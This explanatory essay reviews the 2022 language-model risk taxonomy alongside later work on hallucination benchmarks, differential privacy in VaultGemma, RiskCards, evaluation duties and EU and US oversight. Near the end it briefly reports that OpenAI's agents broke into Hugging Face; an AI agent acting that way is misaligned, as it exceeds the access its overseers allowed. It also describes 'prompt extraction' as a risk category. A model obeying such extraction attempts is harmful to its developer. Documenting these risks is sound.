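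Newer tests separate how much a model knows from how often it guesses. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about

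(100% − 39%) × 81% ≈ 49%

of all the questions, more than it got right. Only three models scored above zero when the test was launched.

Models have since learned many more facts. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 57%. By September, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, so MiniCPM5-1B did not necessarily know much, but its result shows that a small model can avoid guessing.

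Models with equal knowledge can also differ in how often they guess. In the 2025 *AA-Omniscience* results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Larger models have more knowledge, but the 2022 paper was right that size would not be enough. Developers must also train models to admit when they don't have an answer.

### Why models still state falsehoods

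The example of Leila's cat illustrated how a model can learn only true sentences and still produce a false one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned a similar idea into a proof. They compared writing true statements with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. For a model whose training text contains no errors, they proved that

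error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − c

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible but false ones. The term c measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the researchers argue that it is usually small after initial training. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is also small. If the model misclassifies 20% of such statements, it must therefore make errors in about 40% of those it writes.

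Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Later training can reduce such errors by teaching the model to say it does not know.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess could only help a model's score. They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure should then decline, because its expected score for answering is

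0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

Changing how the field scores its tests would supplement the remedies in the 2022 paper. Retrieval and web search reduce false statements, but when a search finds no clear answer, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Changing the scoring would also be a concrete way to shape "norms and institutions on truth", which the 2022 table recommends without much detail.

### Differential privacy, then and now

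In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that differential privacy might be impractical for text collected from the web. In 2022, they wrote that researchers had used it only to fine-tune small models and had not yet established whether it would work for training a model from scratch on large amounts of web text.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google did this with a model of one billion parameters. Borja De Balle Pigem, one of the project's technical leads, is probably the Borja Balle who co-wrote the taxonomy. The training dataset had 13 trillion tokens and included web pages, computer code and scientific articles. Training involves calculating how each example would change the model's parameters. The team limited the size of each of these changes and added random noise, so that no single example could have much effect. The team also processed about 518,000 examples at a time, which helped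 the useful signal stand out from the noise.

The standard definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models, the training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. For VaultGemma, ε was at most 2 and δ was about one in ten billion. Adding or removing one example could therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ.

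The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. The team found no exact or close copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

The protection is limited because each protected example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything about one person. If someone's address appeared in many sequences, the guarantee for a single sequence would not fully protect it. The dataset could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

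Privacy also made the model much less capable. *VaultGemma* puts its overall usefulness at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. The model scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google answered the question that the 2022 paper left open, but only for a small model and with a loss of ability that many developers would not accept.

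Protecting privacy may also make false statements more likely. Differential privacy prevents a model from learning much from any single example, so the model will struggle to learn facts that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) addresses this conflict. VaultGemma's low trivia score is consistent with such a conflict, but it does not show how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

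## Why the paper holds developers responsible, and who decides what is safe enough

In a single paragraph near the end of the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues argue that the organisations that build language models are responsible for much of the work of carrying out the measures it recommends. They took most of the paragraph from the 2021 report, but softened one claim and added a premise.

### The argument

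"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" says that research organisations working on language models have a responsibility to address many of the risks. It gives five premises to explain why this is especially true at present.

| Step in the argument | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Research reaches products quickly, so outsiders struggle to anticipate risks | Transition times "are short" | Transition times "can be short" |
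| Training or adapting a model takes rare skill and costly computing | Included | Same |
| Few people can examine raw models | Included | Same |
| The same organisations often train models and develop applications | Included | Same |
| Early research and training may be the best time to treat some risks | Absent | Added |
| **Conclusion:** responsibility falls "significantly" on developers | Included | Same |

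Speed matters because regulators and university researchers need time to study a model before people start using products built on it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for instance, was based on GPT-3 and appeared about a year after it. Skill and computing power matter because outsiders who lack them cannot easily build a comparable model to study. And if one company both trains the model and sells the product, it cannot leave problems for another company to fix.

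The change to "can be short" makes the claim about speed easier to defend, since a few fast cases are enough to support it. It weakens the argument only slightly, because outsiders cannot tell in advance which models will reach the public quickly. The added premise also makes the argument less dependent on speed, because the developer would still choose the training text even if every product took ten years to arrive.

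That premise is slightly at odds with the 2021 report, in which Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that later measures can be more practical than treating a risk at its origin. Both claims can be true of different risks. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues support early work by citing a safety engineering principle that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. They also cite Collingridge's dilemma, that early tests have more influence on a technology but later ones give more accurate information.

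The 2022 paper made the duty more prominent. The abstract of the 2021 report only mentioned a discussion of organisational responsibilities, whereas the new abstract states that organisations have a responsibility "to engage with the mitigations". But "engage with" is mild, because a company could consider a measure, reject it and still claim to have engaged with it.

### From being able to being obliged

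All five premises describe what developers can do or what other people cannot. They do not include the claim that whoever can prevent a harm ought to, and ability alone does not create much of a duty. A strong swimmer who happens to be at a lake should perhaps try to save someone who is drowning, but has no duty to make the lake safe. An owner who charges people to swim there does have that duty, because the owner exposes them to the danger and profits from their visit.

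Developers are more like the owner than the swimmer. Stated more fully, the missing step might be that an organisation ought to reduce a risk if it creates that risk for others and can reduce it more effectively than anyone else, at a reasonable cost. Weidinger and colleagues come close to this in their introduction, where they describe responsible innovation as anticipating risks, consulting other people and acting on the results. That describes what a responsible developer does but does not show why every developer must do it.

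Developers could dispute what "at a reasonable cost" requires. VaultGemma used differential privacy to protect its training data but became much less capable as a result, and a developer might argue that no one has a duty to go that far. The principle works well for prejudice and leaks that come from the training text, because the developer selects that text. With fraud, the criminal is also responsible, but this does not excuse a developer who could easily have blocked it. The principle works least well for inequality and job losses, which depend on employers and governments as much as on any model. The authors hold developers responsible for "many" of the risks, not all of them, so their conclusion can still hold despite these differences.

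Stating the duty openly also has a practical purpose. The 2022 paper warns that people who see a chatbot as human-like may hold it responsible for what it does, and so overlook the company that made it.

### What openly released models change

The premise about access applies best to models that companies keep to themselves. Some developers instead publish a model's parameters, so anyone with suitable equipment can run, test and alter it. Developers were already doing this when the authors wrote the 2022 paper, and some of the paper's evidence came from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released.

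Outsiders can also learn something about closed models. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), Derczynski, Kirk and five colleagues, all at universities or a public research body, collected harmful outputs from models made by OpenAI, Cohere and EleutherAI. But researchers who test a model through its maker's online service can see only what it writes, and cannot check what was in its training text.

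Open release also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Derczynski and colleagues describe a chain in which one organisation releases a model, a second developer downloads it, trains it further and publishes the result, and a third puts that version into a customer-service product. They conclude that they cannot specify who must assess which version, but they insist on careful documentation for any model that has many users or a risky use, such as mental health or law.

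A defender of the 2022 paper could answer that open release makes the developer's duty more urgent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it releases the model openly, it cannot recall downloaded copies, so its best chance to prevent harm is before release. After that, it seems fair that people who adapt the model should answer for their changes. The defender would be conceding that others can examine a model too, but would still hold that developers must examine it first.

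### Self-assessment or outside scrutiny

In their paragraph on responsibility, Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind while it was building Gopher, argue that because few people can examine a model, those few have a duty to do so. The same shortage of access could also give them a duty to let more people in, but the paragraph does not draw that conclusion. The duty it does assert gives DeepMind more work, so the argument is not simply self-serving. But it also leaves a company in charge of the evidence about its own product, and access is scarce partly because the company chose to limit it.

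Derczynski and colleagues call this an intrinsic conflict of interest. In their view, a company that assesses its own model can reduce the conflict by using a standard method and being open about the process, but cannot remove it. They recommend that the assessor be largely separate from the provider.

However, developers' duty to address risks does not give them the sole right to judge whether they have done enough. The 2022 paper also recommends working with communities that understand the risks. Some checks have to start inside the company, because outsiders cannot inspect training data before training begins unless the developer shows it to them. This justifies self-assessment at the start, but not relying on it alone, because the developer can give independent testers access before release.

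### When a model is "safe enough"

A test can measure how often a model fails, but someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues call this limit a "normative performance threshold", meaning that it is a judgement about what should count as good enough.

An invented example shows why one threshold will not suit every use. Suppose that a model answers one question in 1,000 wrongly. A novelist who asks it for historical details may never notice. A pharmacy chain that asks it 5,000 questions a day about doses would receive, on average,

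5,000 × 0.001 = 5

wrong answers a day, and any of them could injure someone. The error rate is the same, but the harm from each error is not. The 2022 paper accordingly calls for stricter requirements where the stakes are higher. It adds that developers may be unable to give strong enough assurances for some very high-stakes uses, which may limit where anyone should use a language model.

The paper then mentions the question of who sets the thresholds but does not pursue it. The 2021 report had gone further under the heading "when is a model 'fair enough'?" Weidinger and colleagues wrote that setting thresholds clearly and accountably requires input from a broad range of people, and that somebody must organise this. They expected disagreement, for instance over which language is unacceptably toxic. The 2022 paper cut three questions they had asked: how to settle such disagreement, whose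 views should count for a given product, and how often to revise the thresholds, since a fixed one could preserve the values of a particular moment.

The conference's length limit may explain why the paper cut the questions about participation, but without them a reader could easily assume that the organisation responsible for reducing a risk is also entitled to decide when to stop reducing it. Developers' skill, computing power and access make them well placed to measure and repair a model, but don't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear.

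A developer that releases a model has in practice treated it as safe enough, even if nobody wrote down a threshold. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues argued that legitimate thresholds must come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or fair deliberation that gives weight to the people affected. Public consultation is slow and, as they acknowledged, can burden the groups it is meant to help. As a first step, they proposed that evaluators identify and document their value judgements, which would at least let outsiders challenge those judgements.

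Judgements about what is safe enough begin before anyone chooses a threshold. A team that measures social bias by how strongly a model links gender to occupations has already decided which kind of bias matters. A model could pass that test and still treat people unfairly because of their religion.

### From a broad list to a particular product

A general list of risks cannot settle whether a product is safe, because thresholds depend on use. Derczynski and colleagues make this objection, calling taxonomies such as the 2022 paper's "invaluable" for mapping harms but "too broad" for individual risk assessments. They distinguish a hazard, which could cause harm, from a risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. Bleach is a hazard, and its risk depends on where people keep it and who can reach it. Similarly, a model's tendency to invent facts may be a high risk when people ask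 it about politics and a low one when they use it to write fiction.

Their alternative is a set of "RiskCards", each describing one specific risk. A card states who could be harmed, how, and under what conditions, and gives a sample prompt with the harmful output. One card covers "prompt extraction", in which a user gets a chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. This causes harm only if the instructions are genuine and an outsider recognises and acts on them. Those at risk include the chatbot's developer, who could lose money or reputation.

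To assess a product, a team first describes it and its expected users, then selects the relevant cards. The assessors need suitable expertise, and for harmful stereotypes, the researchers consider members of the stereotyped group the best experts. The assessors try to provoke each harm by hand, record both successful and unsuccessful attempts, and write a report.

This is a fair objection to using the taxonomy as a safety checklist, but less so to the taxonomy itself, which covers raw models and deliberately leaves out particular products. The two tools also work together, since each RiskCard lists where its risk falls in existing taxonomies, and assessors can use those categories to find relevant cards. Derczynski and colleagues reprint the 21 headings of the 2021 report for this purpose, not the revised 2022 list.

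RiskCards involve manual testing, which is expensive and can distress assessors by repeatedly exposing them to harmful text. The researchers made cards only for harms they could document, so the method is less suited to the anticipated risks that make up half of the 2022 list. They also warn that companies could treat the cards as a box-ticking exercise, since documenting a risk does not reduce it.

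### Dividing the work

Judging a product in context takes knowledge that the model's developer may not have. In a 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues therefore divided evaluation into three layers and asked who was best placed to study each. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and six had also worked on the taxonomy.

| Layer | Question about misinformation | Who is best placed to lead |
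|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system tend to produce false statements? | Developers of the AI system |
| Human interaction | Do those statements mislead the people who use it? | Developers of the application |
| Systemic impact | Does widespread use damage trust in shared information? | Governments, civic groups and other outsiders |

As in the 2022 argument, duties go to whoever has the knowledge and means to carry them out. But here the duties are spread more widely, because different groups know different things. Application developers can observe their users, while public bodies can follow effects on society over many years. The authors also give every group some responsibility for each layer, and they see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too.

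Independent evaluation also has a technical advantage. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target, so developers who can see a safety test may improve a model's score without making the model safer. The authors recommend that outside evaluators keep some tests secret, and that the people who run safety assurance tests be separate from those who build the system.

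Governments and civic groups have the leading role in studying effects on society, but application developers often hold the best data on how people use a system. Outsiders cannot study these effects well unless developers share that data or the law requires them to.

### Who holds these duties now

The European Union has turned some of these duties into law. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those obligations a year later. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

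The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk" had to answer extra questions about their additional obligations, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act uses that term for risks that could spread widely from the most capable models.

The Act also places duties on organisations that use AI systems. For example, a shop must tell customers if its cameras analyse their emotions. Some requirements depend on how a system is used, much as the 2022 paper recommended for thresholds. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk, though the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

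Regulators with legal powers over a company may still not know what is happening inside it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Each promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each also committed to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

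These commitments combine self-assessment with outside scrutiny, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. If so, an auditor could confirm that a company had met its standards even if no one outside the company had agreed that they were strict enough.
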